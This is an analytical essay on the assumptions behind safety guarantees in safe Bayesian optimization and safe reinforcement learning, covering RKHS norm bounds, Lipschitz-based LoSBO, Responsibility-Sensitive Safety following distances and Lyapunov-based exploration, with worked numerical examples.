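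The algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues, which stayed safe on all six simulated machines, replaces the expert with a simulation. In each round it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measured scores, up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of about 500 kernels. The kernels centred on the tried options get whatever weights make the function fit the data, and the rest get random positions and random weights between −1 and 1. Because the algorithm built these functions, it can calculate their norms. It sorts them, discards some of the highest as outliers, and uses the highest remaining norm as B. (A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can raise B but plays no part in the guarantee.)

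Apart from noise, each random function is the smoothest function s plus a random part that, like the dip, is zero at every tried option. The algorithm uses 1,000 of these random parts to estimate how much norm may be hidden. The estimate falls as trials accumulate, because they leave less room for hidden parts, whereas a B guessed in advance stays the same. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) tested an earlier version of the method on a function with a true norm of 1. The lowest value that the method would accept as an upper bound fell from 5.71 with 5 samples to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

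Under the theorem in the 2025 paper, the estimate B is at least ‖f‖ with probability at least 1 − γ, and this holds with confidence at least 1 − κ. The γ allows for the possibility that f is rougher than nearly all functions of its kind, and the κ for the possibility that the 1,000 draws are unusually smooth. With the experiments' values of γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the algorithm may discard about 78 of the 1,000 norms. After including δ = 0.01 for measurement noise, the whole search is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 percent, at 99 percent confidence. That is lower than the 99 percent on a SafeOpt certificate with the same δ, but it makes some allowance for an error in B, which SafeOpt's figure does not.

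To test the estimate, Tokmak and colleagues created 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The algorithm underestimated the norm of only two, while γ alone would allow about 20. They also tuned the controller of a real pendulum for 30 rounds without an unsafe experiment. The 200-function test is good evidence that the method works on functions like those it generates, since both are finite sums of randomly placed kernels. It gives little indication of how the method would do on functions that arise in other ways.

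The theorem requires the norm of f and the norms of the random functions to be independent draws from the same distribution. But the drone's score function was not generated by choosing 500 random weights, as Tokmak and colleagues concede. In the setting SafeOpt assumes, f is fixed, and no one has access to the natural process that produced it. They write that by generating random functions they impose a prior on f and are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting.

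The guarantee now depends on the range of the random weights, much as it used to depend on B. With 500 kernels and weights between −1 and 1, a random function typically has a norm of about 13 before any data arrive. With weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the typical norm would be 1.3. In a *PACSBO* experiment with weights limited to 0.04, the algorithm stayed safe, but *PACSBO* notes that with so small a range it may rely on the neural network's estimate alone, and the guarantee then means little. That version makes a slightly different assumption, that the random functions' average norm is at least as high as the true norm, and the paper acknowledges that one can construct functions that violate it.

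### Extrapolating from finer and finer grids

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm from the way the lower limit ‖s‖ rises toward ‖f‖ as the grid gets finer. For Matérn kernels and others of finite smoothness, and for functions somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires, the gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing h. The first algorithm computes ‖s‖² on successively finer grids, fits a curve of the form c − c′h^b, and takes √c as the norm, because c is the curve's value at zero spacing. The second algorithm, which is meant to give an upper limit, fits the changes from one grid to the next and adds up the changes predicted for all finer grids.

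On one-variable test functions with known norms, both algorithms came within 0.6 percent of the true norm. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but their results contain an exception. For sin(2πx) with the roughest kernel, it returned 4.49873, while the true norm is 4.49880. A small safety margin would cover this error, but it shows that the method estimates an upper bound without guaranteeing one. Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" and compare them to using the normal distribution in statistics, where the theory is exact in the limit and the user assumes that a finite sample is close enough.

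The user of the grid method must likewise assume that the grid is already fine enough for the observed trend to continue. A dip between two grid points would break the trend, and the theorem does not exclude one, because it establishes that some constant governs the size of the gap but not how large that constant is. With 513 points on a range of length 2, however, neighbouring points are only about 0.004 apart. The dip would have to be narrower than that, and an engineer may well have physical reasons to rule out such an abrupt change.

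The method needs noise-free values of f on a dense grid, and every grid point must be safe to query. The tests used up to 513 points for one variable and 6,561 for two. At the density of the two-variable grid, six variables would need about 280 billion points. The theory also does not yet cover the squared exponential kernel.

These demands are reasonable in the application that Wenzel and colleagues chose, a controller for a chemical reactor. The controller solves an optimization problem at every step, which can take too long, so engineers want to replace it with a quick approximation and know how large the error can be. The function f is the controller's control law, which a computer can evaluate thousands of times without noise or danger. The estimated norm was about 46, and the resulting error limits for an approximation built from 50 points held at all 10,000 points of a check grid.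 The method is an advance for problems of this kind. It does not help with a drone that can make only 30 noisy flights, and Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy and restricted access to future work.

### One premise for another

The dip also shows why none of these methods could have worked from data alone. Suppose a procedure uses a finite set of measurements to compute an upper limit on the norm. Adding a deep enough dip to s pushes the total norm above that limit without changing the measurements, so the procedure returns the same limit, which is now false. The procedure can be right only if a premise, rather than the data, excludes such functions. That premise may be an expert's safety factor, a range of random weights, or an assumption that a trend continues below the grid spacing.

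The norm bound is still in common use. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known one and cites many earlier papers that do the same. Three of the four people who devised the random-function method returned to a known norm bound in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, which changes the noise assumption instead. Its algorithm doesn't need SafeOpt's sub-Gaussian noise with a known R, but it does need the ability to draw samples from the noise distribution. That can be easier to defend for someone with a good model of the sensor.

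Replacing a premise in this way is progress if the new premise is easier to judge. Fiedler and colleagues propose that every assumption that safety depends on should have a clear meaning for practitioners and a clear connection to what they already know about their field. "No feature narrower than the grid spacing" meets this standard fairly well. "Norm below 5 under a Matérn kernel with length-scale 0.1" meets it badly, and "resembles a sum of 500 random kernels" is hardly better. The random-function method could come closer if a manufacturer measured many machines of one model and used their score functions in place of the random ones. The premise would then be that the next machine is like the others from the same factory, which quality engineers know how to investigate.

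A Bayesian would say that any inference from tried options to untried ones needs a prior, and that B is a crude one because it excludes every function above a certain norm without assigning probabilities to the rest. On this view, it would be better to state a full probability distribution. In the example, a dip of 1.0 at x* is 3.33 standard deviations under a GP prior with the same kernel, and a dip at least that deep has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. This is more informative than simply ruling the dip out, and a prior can also express doubt about the norm, which δ cannot. Tokmak and colleagues defend their method in similar terms, arguing that SafeOpt's bound also restricts which functions are possible and that their own restriction at least takes the data into account.

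The reply is correct but limited, because the figure of 1 in 2,300 comes largely from the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each function by the probability that the function gives to the data. A function with the dip and the same function without it give the data the same probability, so thirty trials leave their relative odds unchanged. If the prior's standard deviation should have been twice as large, the dip is only 1.67 standard deviations deep, and the probability is about 1 in 21. A Bayesian can treat the standard deviation as unknown and learn it from the scores, and scores that vary gently will then make hidden dips less probable. This step relies on the prior's assumption that the function is about as rough where it hasn't been tested as where it has.

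A premise that data cannot confirm may still be reasonable to rely on. No finite set of measurements confirms any general claim, and engineers still build bridges. But their confidence in a steel beam rests on tests of many similar beams and on an understanding of why those beams are similar. Someone who asserts a norm bound for a new drone usually has no comparable tests or understanding to support it.

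## Can safety rest on premises that an engineer can judge?

An engineer who cannot vouch for a norm bound may still be able to say how fast a score can change when a gain changes. SafeOpt already uses such a slope limit, L, alongside the norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues show that L is enough to keep the search safe if the user also knows the largest possible measurement error. They call the resulting algorithm Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO).

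### One measurement, one safe radius

Suppose that a trial of option x gives the score y, and that measurement noise never exceeds E. LoSBO then certifies every option x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

SafeOpt applies the same rule with the GP's lower bound ℓ(x) in place of y − E. If the measured score is 1.0, E = 0.2, L = 2 and h = 0, the true score at x is at least 0.8. A function that falls at a rate of at most 2 needs a distance of at least 0.4 to lose 0.8, so every option within 0.4 of x is safe. In general,

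f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is SafeOpt's proof, except that the second step uses the noise bound (y exceeds f(x) by at most E) instead of the GP's band. The first safe trial comes from the seed set, and LoSBO runs every later trial at an option it has already certified.

This argument does not use the GP. LoSBO still uses one to choose which safe option to try next, but a bad GP can only waste trials. LoSBO therefore drops two of SafeOpt's five premises, that f belongs to the RKHS of the chosen kernel and that its norm is at most B. It keeps the slope limit and the safe seed set, and it needs a stricter premise about noise.

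With LoSBO, users can re-estimate the kernel's length-scale during the search, which would void SafeOpt's certificate. They can also set β as they like, so the rule of thumb β = 2 doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee contains no δ, so if the premises are true, no run includes an unsafe trial. Fiedler and colleagues therefore call it deterministic, but it is just as conditional as SafeOpt's. If the true slope limit in the example is 4, f might reach the threshold at a distance of 0.2, and points that LoSBO certifies at distances between 0.2 and 0.4 may be unsafe.

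The same proof works if the noise bound differs between options or changes over time. An engineer who knows that a sensor gets worse at high speed can therefore set a larger noise bound for high-speed options. The user can also replace the constant slope with any other rule for how far the score can fall over a given distance.

### The price of a strict noise bound

LoSBO certifies options from each measurement separately, so a single bad reading can add options that may be unsafe. Suppose the true score at x is 1.0 and the noise is at most 0.2. A reading of 0.8 correctly certifies a radius of 0.3, and a reading of 1.2 correctly certifies a radius of 0.5. But if a faulty sensor returns 1.6, LoSBO certifies a radius of 0.7, although the slope limit supports only 0.5, and the extra options stay in the safe set permanently.

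Gaussian noise has no largest possible error, so no value of E is strictly valid for it. If the user sets E to three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 will be too high by more than E, and the chance of at least one such reading in 30 trials is about 4 percent. With 3.5 standard deviations, the chance falls below 1 percent. The certificate is then probabilistic, like SafeOpt's, but it still doesn't need a norm bound.

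Noise also causes false alarms. An option whose true score is just above the threshold h can produce a measurement below it, and the operator may stop the machine unnecessarily. Fiedler and colleagues suggest entering twice the real noise bound as E. Every option that LoSBO certifies then has a true score at least one noise bound above h, so its measured score cannot fall below h. In the example, this shrinks the radius from 0.4 to 0.3.

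### Faster search without a proof that it succeeds

Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoSBO on the 100 random functions they had used to test false norm bounds. LoSBO made no unsafe trials. It failed to start exploring in 0.018 percent of the runs, compared with 30.40 percent for SafeOpt with the correct norm. On average, LoSBO got 90.90 percent of the way from the threshold to the maximum, while SafeOpt got 82.45 percent of the way with the correct norm and 88.75 percent with β = 2.

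They also gave both algorithms a GP whose length-scale was four times too long. SafeOpt then made unsafe trials even though it had the correct norm. The paper reports a rate of 12.57 percent across all runs, but only 943 in 10,000 (9.43 percent) for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, because an average cannot exceed the worst case. Both are far above the 1 percent that δ allowed. A wrong length-scale cannot make LoSBO unsafe.

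LoSBO's lack of safety violations follows from its theorem, because the researchers calculated L from the test functions and added 10 percent. The experiments therefore show how well LoSBO searches when L is valid, but not whether an engineer could have supplied L. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with a norm bound four times too low, but they did not test LoSBO with L too low by the same factor. The noise was also small, at most 0.01 for functions that can in principle reach 10. LoSBO subtracts E from every reading and never averages readings, so larger noise would probably hurt its performance more.

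LoSBO has no proof that it eventually finds the best option it can safely reach. SafeOpt's proof of this requires the same GP band to control both safety and exploration, and LoSBO separates the two. If LoSBO's band is too narrow and its upper end falls below the true score, the algorithm may miss an option from which it could have expanded the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such failures are possible, but saw none. A user whose search is stuck can increase β mid-run to widen the band without affecting safety.

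Each trial certifies a ball around the tried option as safe, so a variant of LoSBO can search these balls directly instead of checking every point on a grid. Fiedler and colleagues consider a grid impractical beyond about three variables. They ran this variant on test functions with two, six and ten variables.

### Is a slope easier to know than a norm?

The case for LoSBO depends on what L means. Fiedler and colleagues describe it as how sensitive the result is to the setting, which engineers already study, and point out that control theory has long worked with known slope limits and bounded noise. In their 2025 summary, they say that L can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and that practitioners have to judge it case by case.

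Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO needs a noise bound and a limit on the function's slope (a Lipschitz constant), that both are unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating an RKHS norm. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the Lipschitz constant more intuitive to estimate from data, but *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) states that nobody can obtain bounds on it for the true function. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* says that finding an upper bound is not trivial, but that a sensitivity analysis or a simulation might help.

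The objection fails when the comparison is with the original SafeOpt. That algorithm needs both L and B, so removing B is a gain however hard L is to find. The objection has more force when it comes from Tokmak and colleagues, because their algorithm uses the norm to limit slopes as well and has no separate L. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* does the same. In these cases, the choice is between two numbers that are both hard to find.

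Tokmak and colleagues are right that a valid L can be hard to find. Measured slopes give only a lower limit on L, and the score can drop sharply where the system becomes unstable. An L large enough to cover that drop makes the certified radius tiny everywhere. In the first example, raising L from 2 to 20 cuts the radius from 0.4 to 0.04. A user who wants to make progress is therefore tempted to choose a lower L, just as SafeOpt users are tempted to choose a lower B.

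A simulator helps with both numbers, because the engineer can use it to try thousands of settings, including dangerous ones, and calculate the steepest slope or estimate the norm. The engineer must then decide how much rougher the real machine might be. If the engineer claims that the real slope is at most twice as steep as in the simulator, a colleague can dispute this by naming a mechanism the simulator leaves out, such as a loose joint or a motor delay. The corresponding claim about the norm also depends on the kernel and its length-scale, and it is hard to see how a colleague could judge it.

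Fiedler and colleagues have therefore shown that safety can be guaranteed without a norm bound, and they argue plausibly that people can discuss L more sensibly than such a bound. They have not shown that the values engineers choose for L are usually valid. Tokmak and colleagues state their objection in a single sentence and compare their algorithm only with SafeOpt, so they have not shown that L is as hard to judge as a norm bound.

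### Two slope limits on a test track

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what judging L involves. Menn and colleagues were the first to use an algorithm of this type on real hardware. They tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a test track, where it drove at about 55 km/h on the straights. They hold that nobody can prove a premise, but that practitioners must be able to judge whether it is realistic.

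They set two safety limits, each on a physical quantity. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. It also had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after an artificial disturbance made the controller treat the car as 1 metre off the path. The second limit excludes controllers that follow curves closely but swing from side to side on the straight.

Each limit needed its own L. For the distance from the path, Menn and colleagues used L = 10 when tuning three parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1. This means that moving one parameter by a tenth of its range changes the largest deviation by at most 1 metre. Someone who has driven the car with different settings can have an opinion on whether that is right. With the noise bound of 0.1 metres from their simulation study, a lap that stays 1 metre inside the limit would certify settings up to 0.09 away, but only for this limit.

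The drone's slope limit would have been harder to judge. It applied to a score that combined several aspects of a flight, and a slope limit has a clear physical meaning only if the quantity it limits does.

The car completed 15 laps while the algorithm tuned one parameter, which improved the controller by about 70 percent, and 13 laps while it tuned three, which improved it by about 28 percent. The car stayed within both limits. During the laps, however, faults in the data link sent false measurements to the algorithm. Menn and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness. But LoSBO's proof assumes that measurement errors stay within E. If the error in a false reading exceeded E, the certificate no longer covered the later laps, even though the car stayed within its limits.

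The slope limits were also less certain than they look. Menn and colleagues based them on expert knowledge and simulation. For the turning rate, they used L = 3 in the simulation study but 1.5 in the experiments on the car. Both values are easy to understand, but the lower one doubles the certified radius. The simulations do not show whether LoSBO's premises made the search safer in this application, because SafeOpt, with its unproven β, had no violations in them either.

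### A certificate made of metres and seconds

Outside machine learning, some certificates rest entirely on quantities that engineers measure. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one for automated driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They wanted an alternative to proving safety through test driving. Human drivers in the United States cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a manufacturer would need to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

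Absolute safety is impossible on the road, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot avoid a crash if another car steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a different goal, that the car should never cause an accident. They turned the legal duty of reasonable care into numerical rules, the simplest of which covers following another car in the same lane.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the rule and its proof. Let the rear car drive at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car takes at most ρ seconds to react, and in that time it accelerates by at most a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than c. The gap between them must exceed

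vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if this is negative.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, assuming that it accelerates the whole time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The proof assumes that b is smaller than c. Comparing the two cars' speeds over time then shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so if the cars have not touched at either moment, they have not touched in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for cars driving toward each other.

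Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car must then keep a gap of 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. Changing one or two premises at a time gives the following distances.

| Premises changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
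| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 111 m |
| Own car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| Own car brakes at 2, front car at 4 m/s² | 151 m |
| Own car brakes at only 2 m/s², front car still at 8 | 207 m |

These premises have the kind of support that a norm bound lacks. A manufacturer can measure reaction times and braking on a closed track, without endangering anyone, and can test many cars of the same model. Anyone who doubts a figure knows what to measure. An engineer can also work out what happens if a premise is false. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car, following only 83 metres behind, brakes at 4 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 34 km/h. Braking at 4.4 m/s² would avoid the collision. In Hasuo's account, the 4 m/s² figure represents comfortable braking, so on a dry road the rear car can usually brake harder.

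On a slippery road, no fixed assumption about braking may be both safe and practical. Tyres can brake a car only as hard as their grip allows, and grip varies with rain, ice, temperature and wear. In the last row of the table, the rear car is on an icy patch while the car ahead is still on dry asphalt, and the required gap is two and a half times the original. A car that assumed this everywhere would stay almost seven seconds behind the next one, and other drivers would keep pulling into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly want to avoid such overly defensive driving, because it would confuse other drivers and block traffic. If a car instead assumed dry asphalt everywhere, its certificate would be void on frosty roads. Choosing the braking rates therefore poses the same dilemma as choosing B and L, except that the car can adjust its premises if it can detect in time that the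 road is slippery.

The formula also takes the positions and speeds of both cars as given. If the sensors overstate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the required gap is almost 4 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem. They propose independent sensor systems that check each other, and they expect to validate these systems with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

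Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values of the premises to discussion with regulators, and Hasuo notes that these values depend on traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicles involved. Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846, an engineering standard issued in 2022, among the efforts to standardize such rules. It sets out which assumptions a safety model for automated driving has to consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. When such assumptions are written down, a regulator can challenge the figure of 8 m/s² without studying the proof.

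Any reasonable figure for the front car's maximum braking leaves out some possibilities. In Hasuo's example, a comet strikes the front car and stops it instantly. The rule ignores this case because nobody would hold the rear car responsible. That reasoning works for the comet, but not for a driver ahead who has excellent tyres and brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child, since that driver has done nothing unusual or wrong. If the certificate assumed a maximum of 8 m/s², the rear car could follow its rule perfectly and still hit the car in front.

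## Which premises are added when the system acts over time?

The rule for following distance covers cars in motion, but its proof relies on known formulas for how cars accelerate and brake. A learning robot often has to find out from data how its actions move it. SafeOpt avoids this problem by treating a whole flight as one trial with one score, after which someone returns the drone to its starting point. A robot that learns while it operates may not be reset. It can take an action that does no harm at the time but leaves it in a state from which every later action leads to a crash.

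### An energy that falls at every step

A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it comes to rest at the bottom. If it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it never leaves the bowl. Control engineers extend this argument to other systems with a Lyapunov function v, which gives every state a number that works like energy. The number is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. For a pendulum that a motor balances upright, the state is the angle and the speed of rotation, and the resting point is the upright position.

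A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state. Let f(x, u) now stand for the state that follows when the system takes action u in state x. Suppose that

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state x with an energy of at most c, apart from the resting point. A system that starts with energy c or less then has less energy after one step, so it is still among these states and the condition applies again. If the dynamics f also have a finite slope limit, the energy falls all the way to zero. The states with energy up to c then form a region of attraction, from which the system always returns to rest. The condition has to hold at all of them, because a step that lowers the energy from 5 to 4 is no use if the next step raises it to 6.

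### Checking the fall with learned dynamics

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a safe-exploration algorithm built on this test. The engineer supplies a rough model of the system, a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe near the resting point. A GP learns the difference between the rough model and the real system. If the norm of this difference is at most B, the GP's band contains the true next state with high probability, which gives an upper bound on the next energy.

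The algorithm searches for a policy that makes the energy fall throughout as large a region as possible. Inside that region, it tries the actions with the most uncertain results, provided the next state would stay inside even in the worst case in the band. The current policy then brings the system back, so nobody has to reset it.

No computer can check infinitely many states one by one. The algorithm therefore checks a grid of states and requires the energy at each to fall by more than a margin, which is

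τ · (L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v).

Here τ is the grid spacing, the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, measured by adding up the absolute differences in all coordinates. L_v, L_f and L_π are upper bounds on the slopes of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy.

If L_v = 1, L_f = 2, L_π = 3 and τ = 0.01, a state between grid points can differ by 0.01 from the one the algorithm checked, and the policy's action there can differ by 0.03, for a total of 0.04. The next state can then differ by twice that, 0.08, and so can its energy. The energy before the step can differ by another 0.01, so the margin is 0.09. If L_f were 3, the margin would be 0.13.

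Suppose a grid state has energy 0.50 and the upper bound on the next energy is 0.40. With the same data, this fall of 0.10 passes the test if L_f = 2 and fails it if L_f = 3. If the user asserts 2 but the true value is 3, the energy at a state between grid points could rise by as much as 0.03, and the proof no longer holds.

Of the three slope limits, only L_f is an assumption about the unknown system. The engineer chooses the Lyapunov function and the policy, so L_v and L_π can be calculated. The algorithm checks whether the energy falls, so the choice of Lyapunov function is not a premise like B. A poor choice shrinks the certified region but does not make the certificate false. Even L_f need not be a separate premise, since a norm bound with a differentiable kernel already implies a slope limit for the unknown part of the dynamics.

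A finer grid reduces the margin, but the number of points grows rapidly with the number of state variables. If each variable has a range of length 1, keeping τ at 0.01 requires 50 points for one variable, 10,000 for two and 1.6 billion for four. A drone has twelve variables for its position, orientation and rates of motion, and would need about 2 × 10³³ points. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a grid that adapts its spacing.

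The margin also affects the safe starting point. An energy below 0.09 cannot fall by more than 0.09, so no state that close to rest can pass the test. In that region, the algorithm relies on the user's claim that the initial policy is safe. A coarser grid or a steeper system enlarges this region.

When the system acts over time, the proof also requires that the sensors reveal the complete state and that nothing except the chosen action moves the system. SafeOpt can treat a gust of wind as noise in the score, but in the Lyapunov proof a gust changes the state and could carry the drone out of the region.

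### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop it from falling once it tilts past a certain angle. Their rough model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too gently and was safe only in a small region. The algorithm trained a neural network with two layers of 32 units as the new policy. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the certified region was larger and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The researchers could calculate the true region because they had written the simulation.

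The experiment used β = 2, like the drone experiment. The Lyapunov argument needs the energy to fall at every state in the region, but this β limits the chance of error only at each state separately. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) lists this experiment's paper among several in control engineering that lost their guarantees by choosing a constant β ad hoc.

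### Exploring without a backup policy

Later methods assume different prior knowledge. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), safe methods that learn a model generally need a coarse model in advance and a safe starting set with a backup controller. The method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) needs neither the model nor the backup controller.

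The algorithm uses a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a car with cruise control, the function is the gap to the car ahead minus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.8 seconds. The system may approach the edge only at a limited rate, which shrinks as the edge gets closer. As long as the GP's band shows that some action obeys this rule, the algorithm picks the qualifying action closest to the ordinary controller's choice. If no action qualifies, it takes the one that looks safest under the most favourable dynamics in the band, measures the result and updates the GP.

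The proof relies on the system taking measurements quickly enough that it cannot reach the edge before some action becomes certifiable again. This is possible because a limited number of measurements, N, is enough and the system moves at a limited speed. The condition on the time between measurements is reversed in the theorem, but the explanation after it correctly calls for a high sampling rate. N grows at least as fast as β², and β includes the norm bound B. If B makes up nearly all of β and the user sets it at half its true value, the calculated time between measurements is at least about four times too long.

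Capone and colleagues simulated a car and a drone, taking 100,000 measurements per second. The car could stop exploring after about six seconds and the drone after about two, and both stayed safe. They then repeated each simulation 100 times at various sampling rates, and some runs failed at low rates.

A backup controller is no longer needed, but the user must now assert that in every state some action obeys the barrier rule with a margin to spare. This claim concerns the unknown dynamics, and the algorithm never checks it. It is easy to defend for a car, because everyone knows what brakes do, but defending it for an unfamiliar machine may take much of the knowledge needed to design a backup controller.

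### Testing a policy on many possible worlds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that safety is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy without assuming something about the dynamics. Its algorithm samples many possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a cost limit under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, so the policy probably meets a slightly looser limit on the real system.

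The number of draws needed rises steeply with B. For four state variables and a 1 percent chance that no draw is close enough, Vignola and colleagues' formula requires at least 13,700 draws if B = 2 and more than 10²² if B = 5. They concede that the number can be large and report that far fewer draws suffice in practice. As with β = 2, using fewer draws may work well, but the theorem does not cover it.

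*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumed slope limits for the dynamics and the cost, as well as a norm bound. The method's 2026 safety proof needs neither slope limit because it uses the random disturbances in the system's motion. These spread the next state over a bell curve, and two bell curves with nearly the same centre give nearly the same average cost, even if the cost jumps sharply between states. The disturbances must be Gaussian with a known size, and the safety margin grows as the disturbances get smaller.

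The guarantee limits a policy's average cost. If a crash costs 1, anything else costs 0 and the limit is 0.1, a policy can crash in one run out of ten and still meet the guarantee. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, the algorithm improved the driving and kept the cost within its limit. The car used a group of neural networks instead of the GP, so the test is evidence for the approach but not for the theorem.

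### The premises side by side

The table compares the later methods with SafeOpt.

| Premise | SafeOpt | Lyapunov method | On-the-fly exploration | Sampling-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at most B | for the score | kept, for the rough model's error | kept, for the dynamics | kept, for the rough model's error |
| Slope limit | for the score | renamed: follows from B and the kernel | dropped | dropped |
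| Noise | sub-Gaussian errors in the score | kept, for measured states | kept, for measured rates of change | replaced by Gaussian disturbances of known size |
| Safe start | safe settings | renamed: a policy that is safe near rest | reduced to a safe first state | renamed: a policy that is safe under every model B allows |
| Sensors reveal the complete state | not needed | added | added | added |
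| Only the action moves the system | not needed | added | added | not needed |
| Some action always obeys the barrier rule | not needed | not needed | added | not needed |
| Limited speed and fast measurement | not needed | not needed | added | not needed |
| Somebody resets the system | needed | dropped | dropped | kept |
| **What the certificate promises** | every tried setting scores at least h | the state stays in the region and returns to rest | the state never leaves the safe set | every policy keeps its average cost within the limit |

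### Do premises multiply with generality?

All three later methods handle a more general task than SafeOpt, and two of them list more premises, but the number depends partly on how each paper divides them. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) lists a norm bound and a slope limit as separate assumptions, while noting that the first implies the second for common kernels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) offers a choice between a norm bound and the assumption that the dynamics are a random draw from a GP with a known slope limit. Comparing what someone has to know about the system, and whether anyone could measure it, is therefore more useful than counting premises.

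There is good evidence that a more general task does not always need more premises. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* describes an algorithm for a rover that explores unknown terrain and must be able to return from every place it enters. This task is harder than SafeOpt's, yet the algorithm needs only a slope limit L and not the norm bound, which was the hardest premise to defend. Instead of using a GP, it averages the measurements taken within a distance λ of each place. The terrain there can differ from that average by at most L · λ, plus an allowance for noise. On real terrain data from Mars, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe places as a GP-based method, with no violations.

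The rover does have to predict correctly where each command will take it. That premise would fail if its wheels slipped on sand, but engineers can test for this. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) also requires no stabilizing initial policy, for systems whose dynamics are partly known.

Modelling the motion can even make a smoothness premise more believable. Suppose a system's distance from its target is multiplied by some factor at each step. Raising that factor from 0.9999 to 1.0001 barely changes a single step but drastically changes the score for a whole run. A norm bound on one step of motion can therefore be much smaller than the bound needed for the final score, and an engineer can relate the one-step bound to masses and friction.

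Better theory cannot remove every premise. Take a system with one state variable, whose next state is a · x + b · u, where x is the current state and u is the action. Suppose that x is 1 and must stay below 2. If nothing is known about a and b, they could be 3 and 0, and the next state would then be 3 whatever action the algorithm chose. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes this point for linear systems and adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had worked out exactly how much prior information is necessary. At a minimum, the user must be able to identify at least one safe controller, and the paper's own requirement comes close to that.

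Some premises become harder to measure as the task grows. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), several machines tune their controllers at the same time, and each has access only to its own settings and those of its neighbours. When a machine outside this group changes its settings, the shared score changes for no visible reason. The method treats this as a change over time and assumes a known bound on the norm of the score as a function of both settings and time.

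In one of their examples, the score function had a norm of 1, and the algorithm used B = 1. But the algorithm used a different kernel from the one that defined this norm, so the match does not show that B was valid. They also simulated a line of trucks in which four followers each tuned a controller for 50 rounds. They assumed a norm bound of 5, and no truck crashed. A bound on a single truck's score depends on physics, which an engineer could at least study in a simulator. The bound of 5 also depends on how quickly the other trucks' algorithms change their settings, which they choose in response to one another.

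## Does a Bayesian bound on harm escape the problem?

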